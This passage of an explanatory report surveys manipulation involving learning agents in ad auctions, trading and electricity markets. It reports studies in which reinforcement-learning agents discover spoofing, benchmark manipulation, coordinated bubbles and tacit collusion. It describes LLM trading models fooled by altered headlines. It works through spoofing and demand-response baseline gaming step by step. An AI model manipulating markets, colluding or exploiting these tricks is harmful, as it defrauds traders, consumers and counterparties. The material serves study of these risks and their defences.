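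The payment has to be larger in a first-price auction. If Ann lowers her bid to 0.20, Bob's program could gain almost 0.30 by outbidding her, so she would have to pay it about 0.30 to stay out. With any fixed bid, the bid and the payment together cost her about 0.50, as much as she paid before. She can save money only by making her bids unpredictable. In both formats, the savings come at the seller's expense, which makes such payments a form of collusion.

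### Lying to one's own agent

Most advertisers don't write their own bidding software. They enter what a click is worth to them, and a program bids on their behalf. Entering the true value may not be their best choice, even though the program tries to maximize whatever they tell it to, because the value they enter also changes how the other bidders' programs learn.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, describe this as a "meta-game" between the users. Each user chooses what information to give their agent, and their payoff is what they earn, measured by their true values, after the agents have played against each other for a long time. They assume that the agents are no-regret learners.

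A player can in effect commit to an action by misreporting its payoffs to its own agent. In the game between the seller of advertising space and the advertiser, the high price always earns the seller 1 more than the low price, so an honest seller's agent learns to charge the high price and both sides earn 1. If the seller instead told its agent that the low price earns 2 more than it really does, the agent would charge the low price, the advertiser's agent would learn to run the large campaign, and the seller would actually earn 2. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player gains by misreporting whenever it has a single best action regardless of what the other player does and commitment would lead to a different outcome, provided it can misreport enough of its payoffs.

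Misreporting to their own agents can also leave users worse off. In another example, two firms decide how much to produce, each with a true cost of 1/2 per unit. If both report honestly, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the lying firm earns 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive to lie, and when each gives its best report in response to the other's, both claim a cost of 2/5 and earn 1/50 each, less than if both had been honest.

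In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) find that users who bid through software agents can gain by lying to their agents about an item's value to them in a second-price auction, but do best by telling the truth in a first-price auction. This reverses the usual advice for people who bid directly, which is to bid their true value in a second-price auction and less than that in a first-price auction.

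In a simulation of five million second-price auctions between two multiplicative-weights agents, one agent had a reported value of 1 and the other 0.50. The first agent won almost every time, as expected, but it paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.50.

The agents stop learning too early. Once the first agent always outbids the second, all its bids win at the same price, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. The second agent loses no matter what it bids, so no bid earns it anything and it never settles on 0.50. It keeps bidding random amounts between 0 and 0.50, and those amounts set the price.

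If the item is worth 0.40 to a user and 0.50 to a rival, the user's agent loses when the user reports that value honestly, and the user gains nothing. If the user instead reports a value of 1, the agent always wins, at an average price of 0.27, and the user gains an average of 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the bidder who values it less.

In a first-price auction, a losing agent can still win by raising its bid, so it always has more to learn. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the bids of two mean-based agents settle into a pattern, the agent with the higher reported value wins and pays about the other's value. The user with a value of 0.40 who reported 1 would then pay about 0.50 and lose about 0.10 each time. The simulations support the assumption that bids settle, though this took very long when both agents had the same value.

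Auctions for several advertising slots can go much worse for the seller. In one simulated example, two advertisers use software to bid for two slots, the lower of which gets half as many clicks, and each pays its own bid. If both advertisers report their true values to the software, the seller receives 31% of what the slots are worth. The seller's share falls to 11% if one advertiser exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other reports a little over half its true value. The advertisers don't have to agree on this, because each report is the best response to the other.

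These results depend on details that may not hold in practice. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which agents that start with a long period of random bidding learn to bid honestly in second-price auctions, and the gain from lying disappears. They also expect the seller to lose less when many advertisers compete, because a third or fourth bidder would often keep the price up, but they say the loss may still be considerable.

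### Evidence from live platforms

The evidence from real ad auctions is mostly about how bidders behave. The studies of Bing did not test whether the platform or a competing advertiser exploited how bidders learn. The gains in this section come from proofs, worked examples and simulations.

Braverman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence of changing reserve prices, which is the closest thing to field evidence about sellers. A seller exploiting a learning bidder would change its reserve price, but so would a seller honestly trying different prices to learn what advertisers will pay.

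The direction of the changes would be stronger evidence. A seller following the second plan of Braverman and colleagues would start each new advertiser at a high reserve and lower it on a schedule, whatever happened to demand. A researcher could test for this by opening several accounts at different times and comparing their prices. If reserves fell as each account aged, regardless of the calendar date, that would be hard to explain as a response to the market. But a platform might have other reasons for charging new advertisers more, and the researcher would also have to show that the pattern earns more from learners than from other bidders.

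A theorem about what a seller could earn by exploiting a bidder's learning doesn't show that any platform does so. The platform would have to know roughly how an advertiser's program learns and keep the advertiser's competitors from disturbing the plan. The more profitable versions also require it to know how long the campaign will last and to give up revenue for much of it. A platform with market power can raise its reserve prices without meeting any of these conditions.

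A platform that supplies the bidding software can choose how the advertiser's program bids, so it doesn't need to steer the program through a series of prices. Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether the software that search engines offer to advertisers minimizes the advertisers' regret, and note that if it doesn't, another company could be expected to offer a better program. An advertiser could check its regret by calculating what fixed bids would have earned over the same period, but it would need data on competing bids and prices, and the platform decides how much of that data to release.

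## Trading: manipulating algorithms that learn from prices and order books

An advertising platform steers a bidding program through the program's results, which can take hundreds of rounds. Trading algorithms learn from other traders' orders and prices as well as from their own results. Anyone who can place an order can therefore change such an algorithm's estimates within seconds, even if its model is no longer being updated.

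### What an order book shows

Most exchanges let traders submit orders at any time. A limit order states how many shares a trader wants to buy or sell and the worst price the trader will accept. If it matches an order already waiting on the other side, the two trade at the waiting order's price. Otherwise it waits in the limit order book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. A small book might look like this:

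| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10.04 | | 500 |
| 10.03 | | 300 |
| 10.02 | | 200 |
| 10.00 | 300 | |
| 9.99 | 700 | |

The highest price any buyer is offering is 10.00, the lowest price any seller is asking is 10.02, and the midpoint is 10.01. Someone who wants to buy 400 shares immediately pays 10.02 for the first 200 and 10.03 for the rest.

A common way to read the book is to compare the shares buyers want, $B$, with the shares sellers offer, $S$:

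$$I = \frac{B-S}{B+S}.$$

This imbalance is zero here because each side has 1,000 shares. A positive imbalance often precedes a price rise, since buyers are more eager to trade than sellers. Suppose an algorithm has learned from past data to estimate the share's value as the midpoint plus $0.04 \times I$. Its estimate is 10.01, so it doesn't buy at 10.02.

Reading the order book helps because each trader knows something different. If 25 traders each have an independent estimate of a share's value that is typically off by 0.10, the average of those estimates is off by about 0.02. Their orders partly reveal the estimates. An algorithm that infers the estimates and trades on them pushes the price closer to the share's value, which also helps traders who never look at the book. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites several studies in which machine learning appears to have made stock prices more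 informative.

Now suppose someone places an order to buy 2,000 shares at 9.99, intending to cancel it. The imbalance jumps to 0.5 and the algorithm's estimate rises to 10.03, so it buys at 10.02. The person who placed the fake order can sell to the algorithm at that price and then cancel the order. The estimate drops back to 10.01, and the algorithm has paid 0.01 too much per share.

This is spoofing, which the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (quoted in Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020). They note that spoofing is illegal and that spoofers profit from traders who act on the misleading signal.

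### Spoofing in simulated markets

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) uses a simulated market to measure how spoofing affects traders who learn from the order book. A longer study with the same title (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) adds possible remedies.

The market trades a single security whose underlying value changes over time:

$$r_t = \max\{0,\ \kappa \bar r + (1-\kappa)\, r_{t-1} + u_t\}.$$

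The random shock $u_t$ moves the value, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the value returns to its long-run average $\bar r$. Traders arrive at random times, see the current value with some error, and use these observations to estimate what the security will be worth when trading ends. They also have private reasons to hold more or less of it, and each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. On arrival, a trader cancels its old order and places a new one for a single unit, to buy or to sell with equal probability.

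The traders use two kinds of strategy. "Zero intelligence" traders ignore the book. They start from their own valuation and ask for a random profit margin. Traders that use heuristic belief learning look at recent orders, estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade, and choose the price with the highest expected gain. In the basic form of this rule, which goes back to Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut, a buyer estimates the chance that a bid at price $P$ will succeed as

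$$f(P) = \frac{T(P) + A(P)}{T(P) + A(P) + R(P)}.$$

$T(P)$ counts past bids at $P$ or lower that traded, $A(P)$ counts sell orders at $P$ or lower, and $R(P)$ counts bids at $P$ or higher that failed to trade.

Suppose the security is worth 10.10 to a buyer. For a bid of 10.00, there are $T + A = 8$ successes and $R = 2$ failures, so the chance of success is 80% and the expected gain is $0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.08$. A bid of 10.04 would succeed 90% of the time but gain only 0.06, for an expected gain of 0.054, so the buyer bids 10.00.

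A spoofer now places six small bids at 10.00, which stay unfilled. They look like failed bids, so the estimated chance that a bid of 10.00 will be filled falls to 8 in 16, and its expected gain falls to 0.05. The spoofer's bids don't lower the estimate for a bid of 10.04, because they are below it. The buyer therefore raises its bid to 10.04, although nothing about the security has changed.

Wang and colleagues simulated many mixtures of strategies and looked for approximate equilibria, in which no trader would gain much by switching to another of the simulated strategies. Without a spoofer, belief learning was the preferred strategy across a range of market conditions. It brought prices closer to the underlying value and increased the traders' total gains.

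A spoofer added to these markets pushed prices in its intended direction, even with a simple strategy. When the traders could readjust, fewer used belief learning, but some still did. The market was still better off with some learners than with none, though the traders' total gains were lower than without spoofing.

Some traders went back to ignoring the order book, which indicates that spoofing reduced the advantage of reading it. In a mixed equilibrium, every strategy in use earns about the same, so traders who still learn from the book do roughly as well as those who ignore it. They have no reason to stop, so the market remains vulnerable to spoofing.

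*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) measured how spoofing affects profits in a simulated market. The market has 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders that compare the price with their own valuation, and 10 fast traders that predict short-term moves from the order book's imbalance. Spoofing reduced the fast traders' profits, and larger fake orders reduced them more, up to a limit. Smaller fake orders drew a weaker reaction and earned the spoofer less.

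Spoofing also works less well when there are more genuine orders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that it was much less profitable, and hurt other traders much less, in markets with high liquidity, where traders can easily buy and sell large amounts. The way the imbalance is calculated may be one reason. If the example book had ten times as many shares at every price, the fake order for 2,000 shares would raise the imbalance to only 0.09 and the algorithm's estimate by less than 0.004, so the algorithm would not buy at 10.02.

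### Hiding part of the book

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy in which the exchange hides the price levels closest to the middle of the order book, on both sides. In the example, hiding one level per side would remove the lines at 10.00 and 10.02. A spoofer wants its fake bid close enough to the best price to influence other traders but far enough away that nobody trades with it. If it can't see the best price, it risks placing the bid too close and having to buy.

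Hiding levels of the order book also keeps that information from honest learners, so it improves the market only under some conditions. Wang and colleagues designed spoofers that send orders to discover the hidden levels, but the cost and risk outweighed the profit.

Learning traders can also defend themselves against spoofing. One variant of belief learning ignores orders at the price levels where fake orders are most likely. Another uses the whole book but adjusts its own order price to correct for the bias in its beliefs. The first variant also discards genuine orders, so it may do worse when nobody is spoofing. Wang and colleagues therefore tested both variants with and without a spoofer.

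### Spoofing on real exchanges

Wang and colleagues describe two studies of real markets. The first used account-level records from the Korea Exchange and found that investors tried to unbalance the order book by placing orders that were unlikely to trade. They usually targeted volatile shares of small companies whose management disclosed little. Such shares tend to be thinly traded, which fits the simulated result on liquidity. The second study examined how spoofers operated in Taiwan's index futures market, how much they earned and how prices reacted.

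These studies are good evidence that people spoof. Showing that the victims were learning algorithms would also require knowing how the traders on the other side made their decisions, but *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) points out that no available data show which traders use which algorithms.

### Manipulation that a learner discovers

A learning algorithm can also learn to spoof. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to study when manipulation is profitable. *Learning Not to Spoof* replaced a hand-written spoofer with an agent rewarded only for profit, and the agent discovered spoofing by itself. When its reward also included a penalty from a program trained to recognise spoofing, the agent avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have.

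*Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) explains how a market maker's algorithm can learn to manipulate other traders. A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. If it has bought too many shares, it wants to sell some. When it also posts a large buy order, other traders see demand and become more likely to take its sell order. An algorithm that tries many combinations of orders will learn that its sell orders fill faster after it posts a large buy order.

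No single order in this pattern is obviously manipulative. The manipulation arises only from the sequence in which the algorithm places the orders, so Cartea and colleagues call it unintentional. Their results apply to any learning algorithm. The more willing the market maker is to bear the risk of holding shares, the more often the best strategy involves manipulation.

They also checked their conditions against Nasdaq data and concluded that the market is conducive to algorithms learning to manipulate the order book. This shows that the opportunity exists, but not whether any deployed algorithm has learned to exploit it. Learned manipulation also matters legally because the Dodd-Frank definition depends on intent, and the algorithm's owner may have had none.

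An agent can also learn to manipulate prices through genuine trades. Many financial contracts have payouts that depend on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from market transactions. Suppose the benchmark is the average price of all shares traded that day, and other traders have exchanged 1,500 shares at 10.00. A trader holds a contract that pays 10,000 times the benchmark. It buys 500 shares at 10.08, paying 40 more than it would at 10.00. This raises the benchmark to 10.02 and the value of its contract by 200.

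In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a manipulator of this kind among zero-intelligence traders with no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator used either a simple zero-intelligence strategy or one found by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose actions. It gained from both its trades and its contract tied to the benchmark, so it did not need to be told to manipulate the benchmark.

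The manipulator did worse on its trades but significantly better on its contract. Trading also became less efficient overall, yet the traders' combined gains rose when the contract was included. In the example, the trader gains 160 after its extra costs, the people who sold to it gain 40, and the other party to the contract loses 200. Someone who checked only whether other traders had lost money could therefore miss the main victim, who may never have traded in that market.

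### Planning around investors who chase price rises

In October 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* brought wider attention to research on AI speculators that exploit positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In the terms used earlier, these investors are the learners and the speculators are the optimizers.

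The basic idea predates AI trading. In 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that well-informed speculators may profit more by pushing a share's price further from its value, because trend followers will then push it further still.

Suppose good news raises a share's value from 100 to 102. Buying 1,000 shares raises the price by 1, and selling 1,000 lowers it by 1. When the price rises, trend followers buy enough to raise it by half as much again. Speculators who know about the news could buy 2,000 shares at an average price of 101, stopping when the price reaches 102. Their shares would then be worth 2,000 more than they paid.

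If they buy 4,000 shares instead, the price goes to 104 and they pay 102 on average. The trend followers see a rise of 4 and push the price to 106. The speculators then sell everything at an average of 104, making 8,000, and the price falls to 102. The trend followers have paid an average of 105 for 2,000 shares now worth 102, a loss of 6,000.

*Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) generalizes the 1990 model to cover both the original result, in which informed speculation destabilizes prices, and a case in which it stabilizes them. The presence of trend followers is therefore not enough to predict a bubble.

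The plan becomes hard to sustain when several speculators compete. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a model that Dou developed with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. It includes trend followers, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs who bet against mispricing but have limited means. The speculators have to buy together and later sell together without communicating.

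Once the price has reached 106, each speculator wants to sell first, because the first to sell gets nearly 106 and the last gets little more than 102. So a plan that suited all of them at the start stops suiting them when the bubble is large. A speculator who deviates from the plan is also difficult to punish if a large bubble never forms.

Goldstein, Dou and Ji tested whether learning algorithms can overcome these obstacles. The speculators used a version of Q-learning with a planning component, which helps them anticipate how their trades will affect later prices and profits. They learned to buy heavily after good news, drive the price above the share's value and then unwind their positions together. They did the reverse after bad news. Ordinary Q-learning, which reacts to past outcomes, did not produce this pattern.

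The algorithms coordinate through the price. In the same group's related work on collusion, they learn that if one of them trades too aggressively, the price crosses a threshold and the others respond by trading aggressively too. The bubble strategy combines several such rules and makes prices more volatile. The destabilizing version emerges when trend following is strong.

Goldstein illustrates the effect with a single simulated price path, which shows the pattern better than it shows how large the effect would likely be in a real market. He considers the results quite credible for real markets because an algorithm, unlike a person in a laboratory, doesn't know whether it is in an experiment. But real markets might still differ, because real trend followers can run out of money or change their strategy, while the simulated ones keep chasing prices however much they lose.

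There is some evidence that learning traders would change their behavior with experience. Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, trained reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated market with and without bubbles. Traders with no experience of bubbles chased short-term price moves and made bubbles larger. Those trained with a bubble traded more on the share's value and tended to dampen later bubbles. An algorithm trained only on calm years could therefore be easy to manipulate, but it might become harder to manipulate after its next retraining.

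The speculators also have to know how many trend followers are in the market. Order books normally don't identify traders, so the speculators would have to infer this from the orders. Mahfouz, Filos and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Opponent Modeling in Auction Markets* (2019), tried to identify four types of simulated traders this way. Their neural network used the two best prices on each side of the book and the trader's order, and identified the right type 88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had more trouble telling trend followers from traders who bet on a trend's reversal, which is the distinction these speculators need most. It was also trained on labelled examples, which outsiders to a real market rarely have.

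The Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that trading programs might learn that volatility is profitable and deliberately cause price swings, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. The warning doesn't rest on an observed case.

### Language models that trade on headlines

Trading systems built on language models can be manipulated through the text they process. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes an experiment by Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov at the University of Liechtenstein. They built ten trading models that use language models to judge whether news is good or bad for a portfolio of stocks. All ten made money over the 14 months ending in April 2025.

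The researchers then altered news headlines in ways that people would barely notice, by replacing letters with nearly identical characters or adding hidden text. The changes fooled every model. In the worst case, altering the news about one stock on one day cut a model's total return by about 18 percentage points. One bad decision can do that much damage because it changes the model's holdings, which affect its later decisions.

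Wang and colleagues compare spoofing to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a trained model. Altered headlines also fit this description. A spoofer risks money because someone may trade with the fake order, while someone who alters a headline risks none but needs a way to get it into the model's news feed. Software that converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters and strips hidden text should stop the crudest altered headlines, but it wouldn't stop a false story in plain English.

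The researchers attacked their own models, so the result shows a weakness in the design but doesn't measure how often anyone exploits it. The 18-point loss was the worst among ten models, and the typical loss may have been much smaller.

### How close autonomous traders are

Many people in the industry doubt that AI agents will soon trade on their own. St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (November 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents could go rogue and human relationships are valuable. Traders have an interest in that conclusion, but the AFM's survey of Dutch firms also supports it. In the slides for his 2026 talk, Goldstein adds that initial theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

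These doubts matter more for the bubble strategy than for spoofing. Speculators need considerable freedom to trade if they are to plan a whole price path. Spoofing requires only that the victim's model read the order book, as some Dutch trading firms' models already do. Use of AI under human supervision is also growing. In a 2025 survey by the Alternative Investment Management Association, a hedge fund trade body, 58% of fund managers expected to use AI more in their investment process, up from 20% two years earlier, according to The Straits Times.

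In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) expects the imbalance between people and AI traders to grow. He argues on theoretical grounds that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents, and that this could make prices harder to interpret. Human traders would then be in the learner's position, facing an optimizer whose plans they cannot work out.

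High-frequency trading firms could settle some of these questions, but they don't normally publish their models' inputs and rewards or how often they retrain them. A firm that found its algorithm had learned to manipulate prices would have legal reasons to keep quiet, and one whose algorithm had been fooled would not want to reveal the weakness. Exchanges and regulators have order records that identify the participants, as Mahfouz and colleagues note. They can use those records to see who placed and cancelled an order and who traded in between, but not whether a learning model made any of those decisions.

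## Electricity markets and grid control

Software trades electricity much as it trades shares, but electricity also has to flow from seller to buyer. A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment. If they fall short, their turbines slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. If the frequency drops too far, automatic switches disconnect some customers to save the rest of the system. Each line can carry a limited amount of power. An overloaded line overheats or switches itself off, and its power shifts to other lines, which may fail in turn.

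The market operator builds these limits into the auction. Generators offer power at various prices, and a program picks the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand everywhere without overloading a line. In many markets each location, or node, has its own price, which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a plant delivers by producing one megawatt (MW) for an hour. Prices at different nodes stay close until a line fills up. Customers beyond the full line then depend on local plants, whose owners can charge more.

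### Where learning agents act

Learning agents can bid on behalf of generators and batteries in wholesale auctions. In Australia's National Electricity Market, each bidder offers power in ten price bands. It fixes the prices the day before but can move quantities between bands until just before each five-minute auction. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes the market's rules. In *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, its staff describe pricing algorithms as pervasive in the market and expect them to use more machine learning.

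Setting bids for a battery is harder than for a gas plant. The cost of selling stored energy now is what it could have earned later, so every offer depends on a forecast of future prices. Operators of electric car fleets face the same choice about when to charge, but they also need the cars charged by the time their owners drive in the morning.

Demand response programs pay customers to use less power when supply is tight. The operator has to estimate what a customer would otherwise have used, usually from recent consumption, and customers can influence that estimate. Suppose the operator averages the last ten days. A factory that normally uses 10 MW could run at 12 MW for ten days, return to normal, and collect payment for a 2 MW reduction. An agent rewarded for these payments could learn this strategy by trial and error if the payments exceed the cost of the wasted power.

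Other agents control equipment directly. They adjust voltages, switch lines to reroute power, or make batteries absorb or release power when the frequency drifts.

### How an agent learns to fill a line

Suppose a city in the East uses 150 MW. Plants in the West offer plenty of power at 20 per MWh, but the line to the East carries only 100 MW. Plant A, in the East, can produce 60 MW at a cost of 18 per MWh. The market caps offers at 100 per MWh.

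If A offers its power at cost, the operator buys all 60 MW from it and 90 MW from the West. The line is not full, so the price is 20 everywhere and A's profit is 120 an hour. If A asks for 100 instead, the operator buys as much as it can from the West, which fills the line, and still needs 50 MW from A. The price in the East rises to 100. A sells 10 MW less than before, but its profit rises to 4,100 an hour. A learning agent can discover this just by occasionally trying a high offer, without knowing that the line exists.

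The city's bill rises from 3,000 to 15,000 an hour. A receives 5,000 of that and the western plants 2,000. The operator collects the remaining 8,000, which is the price difference on the power that crosses the line. It usually passes this money on to the line's owners or to traders who hold rights to it.

Suppose there is also a plant B in the East, with a cost of 40 per MWh. It stood idle while the price was 20, but a learning agent that keeps testing offers will find that they have become profitable.

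| Situation | A's offer | A sells | East price | A's profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, A offers at cost | 18 | 60 MW | 20 | 120 |
| No rival, A fills the line | 100 | 50 MW | 100 | 4,100 |
| B has 50 MW and competes | just under 40 | 50 MW | about 40 | about 1,100 |
| B has 30 MW and offers at cost | 100 | 20 MW | 100 | 1,640 |
| B has 50 MW and also asks for 100 | 100 | 25 MW | 100 | 2,050 |

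With 50 MW, B can replace A completely, so the two undercut each other until A's price settles just below B's cost. With only 30 MW, B leaves 20 MW of the city's remaining need unmet. A earns more by selling that 20 MW at the price cap than by undercutting B to sell more, so B's arrival doesn't lower the price.

In the last row, both plants ask for 100 and split the sales. B makes 1,500 an hour, compared with nothing when it competes. Either plant could almost double its profit by asking for slightly less, so this outcome lasts only if each has learned that undercutting leads to worse results later. The price is 100 in three of the five rows, but only the last involves anything like collusion.

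### Simulated generators

Researchers have simulated generators that learn for years. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020), for example, uses such simulations to study how large companies could raise prices in a day-ahead market modelled on the UK's. It is harder to distinguish collusion from the market power that a single plant gains when a transmission line is full.

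*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) studies four generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW, serving a seven-node grid with demand of 66 to 96 MW. Any three generators could have met all the demand if the lines had no capacity limits. Each generator used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, to choose how steeply its offers rose above its cost. The price cap was €4,000 per MWh. After each round, a generator received data on its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not on its rivals' offers.

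The generators trained for 100,000 market rounds in each of 18 settings, which varied the demand, the spread of costs and whether line limits applied. Prices were generally modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much higher with them. With line limits, markups were larger when demand was high and the generators' costs were similar.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then picked three suspicious cases and forced one generator in each to maximize its immediate profit. In the two cases with low demand, rivals responded by cutting their offers, which hurt the deviating generator, and later raised them again. When all the generators took turns making their most profitable short-run offers, the initial gains were followed by profits that were generally lower than before. Neither pattern appeared in the third case, which had medium demand, so they attribute its high prices to the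 structure of the grid.

They also retrained the agents with almost no memory and little weight on future profits. The punishments disappeared, but offers did not systematically fall. Line limits therefore explain a good part of the high prices even in the two cases that look collusive.

The three cases were the most suspicious of the 18, and the test grid was designed in earlier work to make collusion possible, so two out of three does not estimate how often learning generators collude. The training method also let part of each agent's software use information about the whole market, which competing companies would not share.

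Training time is another limitation. At one round every five minutes, 100,000 rounds take almost a year, and with hourly prices they take more than eleven. Demand and costs never changed in the simulation, but a real generator would see both change many times in that period. A company could train its agent in a simulator instead, but it would have to guess how its rivals learn. The simulated rivals would also make the environment non-stationary for one another, a problem Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024) examine in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*.

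### Batteries that learn together

A battery earns the difference between its buying and selling prices. Its own trades narrow that difference, because buying raises the low price and selling lowers the high one, so a large fleet can earn more by trading less. Households can have the same incentive. Eschenbaum and Greber (2026), in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, model homes with solar panels and batteries that trade on a shared platform. Homes that account for their effect on prices sell less and use their batteries less than homes that ignore it.

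The best-known work on batteries controlled by learning algorithms is by Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They simulated a few companies that each operated a fleet of batteries for many households. Each company used its own Q-learning algorithm, whose only inputs were past market prices and its own payoffs. The algorithms quickly learned to behave as if they were colluding, although they could not communicate and were programmed only to raise their own payoffs.

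Abada and Lambin argue that this could come from too little exploration rather than clever strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma between two fleets, for example, each might earn 3 a round if both hold back energy and 1 if both sell freely. If only one sells freely, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing.

Suppose a fleet first tried selling freely when its rival was doing the same, so it values selling freely at 1 and holding back at 3. If its step size is 0.1 and it ignores future rounds, each trial of selling freely against a rival that holds back moves its estimate a tenth of the way to 4. The estimate passes 3 after 11 trials. A fleet that tries selling freely once every hundred rounds therefore needs about 1,100 rounds, and if it stops experimenting before then, it holds back permanently.

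Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) develop this explanation in *Collusion by mistake*. They show that cooperation between simple Q-learners without memory does not last if the learners keep exploring at a constant rate forever, but that they may never discover competition if exploration fades too fast. In simulations of a market where firms choose quantities, more exploration led to less cooperation. More advanced learners, including actor-critic networks, did not settle into cooperation.

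TD3 is also an actor-critic method, yet Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's generators did learn to punish deviations. The two markets differ, and the generators trained with shared information, so it is unclear whether better algorithms make collusion in power markets more or less likely.

*Algorithms in Power Markets*, Abada and Lambin's summary of an early version of the battery study, reports that adding a player who tried to maximize everyone's welfare, or to minimize excess profits, made no significant difference. Giving each small participant its own independent algorithm, instead of letting a few companies run large fleets, worked better. So did having a regulated participant, such as the grid operator, trade actively while the algorithms were still learning, which led them to learn to compete.

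Zhang (2023) retested some of these ideas in an undergraduate thesis, *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*. A welfare-maximizing agent again failed to raise welfare, as did limits on battery size and output, but a suitable tax or a scheme of rewards and punishments raised it.

Intervening during learning fits the exploration explanation, since an algorithm that has stopped experimenting has little chance to discover that competing is profitable. But it would be hard in practice. If a company trains its agent in a private simulator, the grid operator cannot take part, and by the time the agent enters the market, it is too late to intervene. Splitting up the algorithms would lose some of the savings that attract households to a large operator.

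### Evidence from Australian batteries

Most evidence on learning agents in power markets comes from simulations. The strongest field study examines bidding software that competitors share, but it doesn't establish that the software learns. That study, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), matched large Australian batteries to the companies that supply their bidding software. Together, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic ran two thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier was known.

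Batteries with the same software tended to change their bids together. That alone is weak evidence of coordination, because two copies of a program with similar forecasts will make similar choices. Eschenbaum therefore tested whether the software gave up profits on one battery to protect others that used it.

Suppose a battery could earn its owner an extra $300 by selling more energy in the evening, but the sale would lower the price and cost other companies' batteries $500. Software that serves only the owner would make the sale. If the software repeatedly declines such sales when the losses would fall on batteries that also use it, it is acting as if their profits counted too. Eschenbaum looked for this pattern by estimating what each battery's stored energy was worth and recalculating the auctions with altered bids.

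The pattern appeared in evening peaks when one supplier's software controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. In that range, the software gave other owners' profits nearly the same weight as its own client's. The bids showed no sign of this below 30%. Above 70%, a single owner usually dominated, which left too few cases to test. Eschenbaum repeated the analysis with 500 comparable groups of batteries that didn't share software, and none explained the bids as well.

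The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year, which is small for a market that supplies most Australians. The estimate assumes that all other bids would have stayed the same. The cost could grow as more batteries connect, and an ordinary competition review would miss it by treating the battery owners as independent. The study could not establish whether the software learned to protect other clients or does so because of its design. Fluence told an Australian review that today's bidding systems differ fundamentally from the pricing algorithms discussed in the AEMC staff paper.

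A disclosure reform in July 2025 gave bidders more information about how much energy the batteries in each region held. The batteries then responded better to shortages, but those with the same software also behaved more alike. AEMC staff had recommended publishing only the minimum that bidders need to bid efficiently. The reform suggests that the same information can have both effects, so a regulator may be unable to remove the risk without losing some of the benefit.

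### Learned controllers under attack

An agent that controls voltage relies on measurements from across the grid, so wrong measurements can lead it to take the wrong action. According to *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), controllers trained with deep reinforcement learning are highly vulnerable to cyberattacks, faulty measurements and extreme operating conditions. The proposed defence is adversarial training, in which the agent practises on measurements that a simulated adversary has altered. The adversary can move measurements only a limited distance from their true values, so the training gives no assurance against larger errors.

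In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) train an agent against an opponent that repeatedly attacks a simulated power grid. The agent reconfigures the grid's connections to keep it running for as long as possible. Repeated attacks are harder to handle than a single failure because the agent has to recover from each one without leaving the grid exposed to the next.

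Training a controller against a simulated opponent prepares it mainly for similar opponents. The experiments with M-FOS showed how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its training partners. A real attacker could also study a finished controller and look for situations its training left out.

### What existing safeguards would stop

A bidding agent normally can't overload a line just by changing its offers, because the auction program rejects any combination of offers that exceeds the limits. The more immediate danger is high prices. But AEMC staff warn that self-learning bidders might profit by pushing the power system to the edge of its safe operating range, where there is less room for error.

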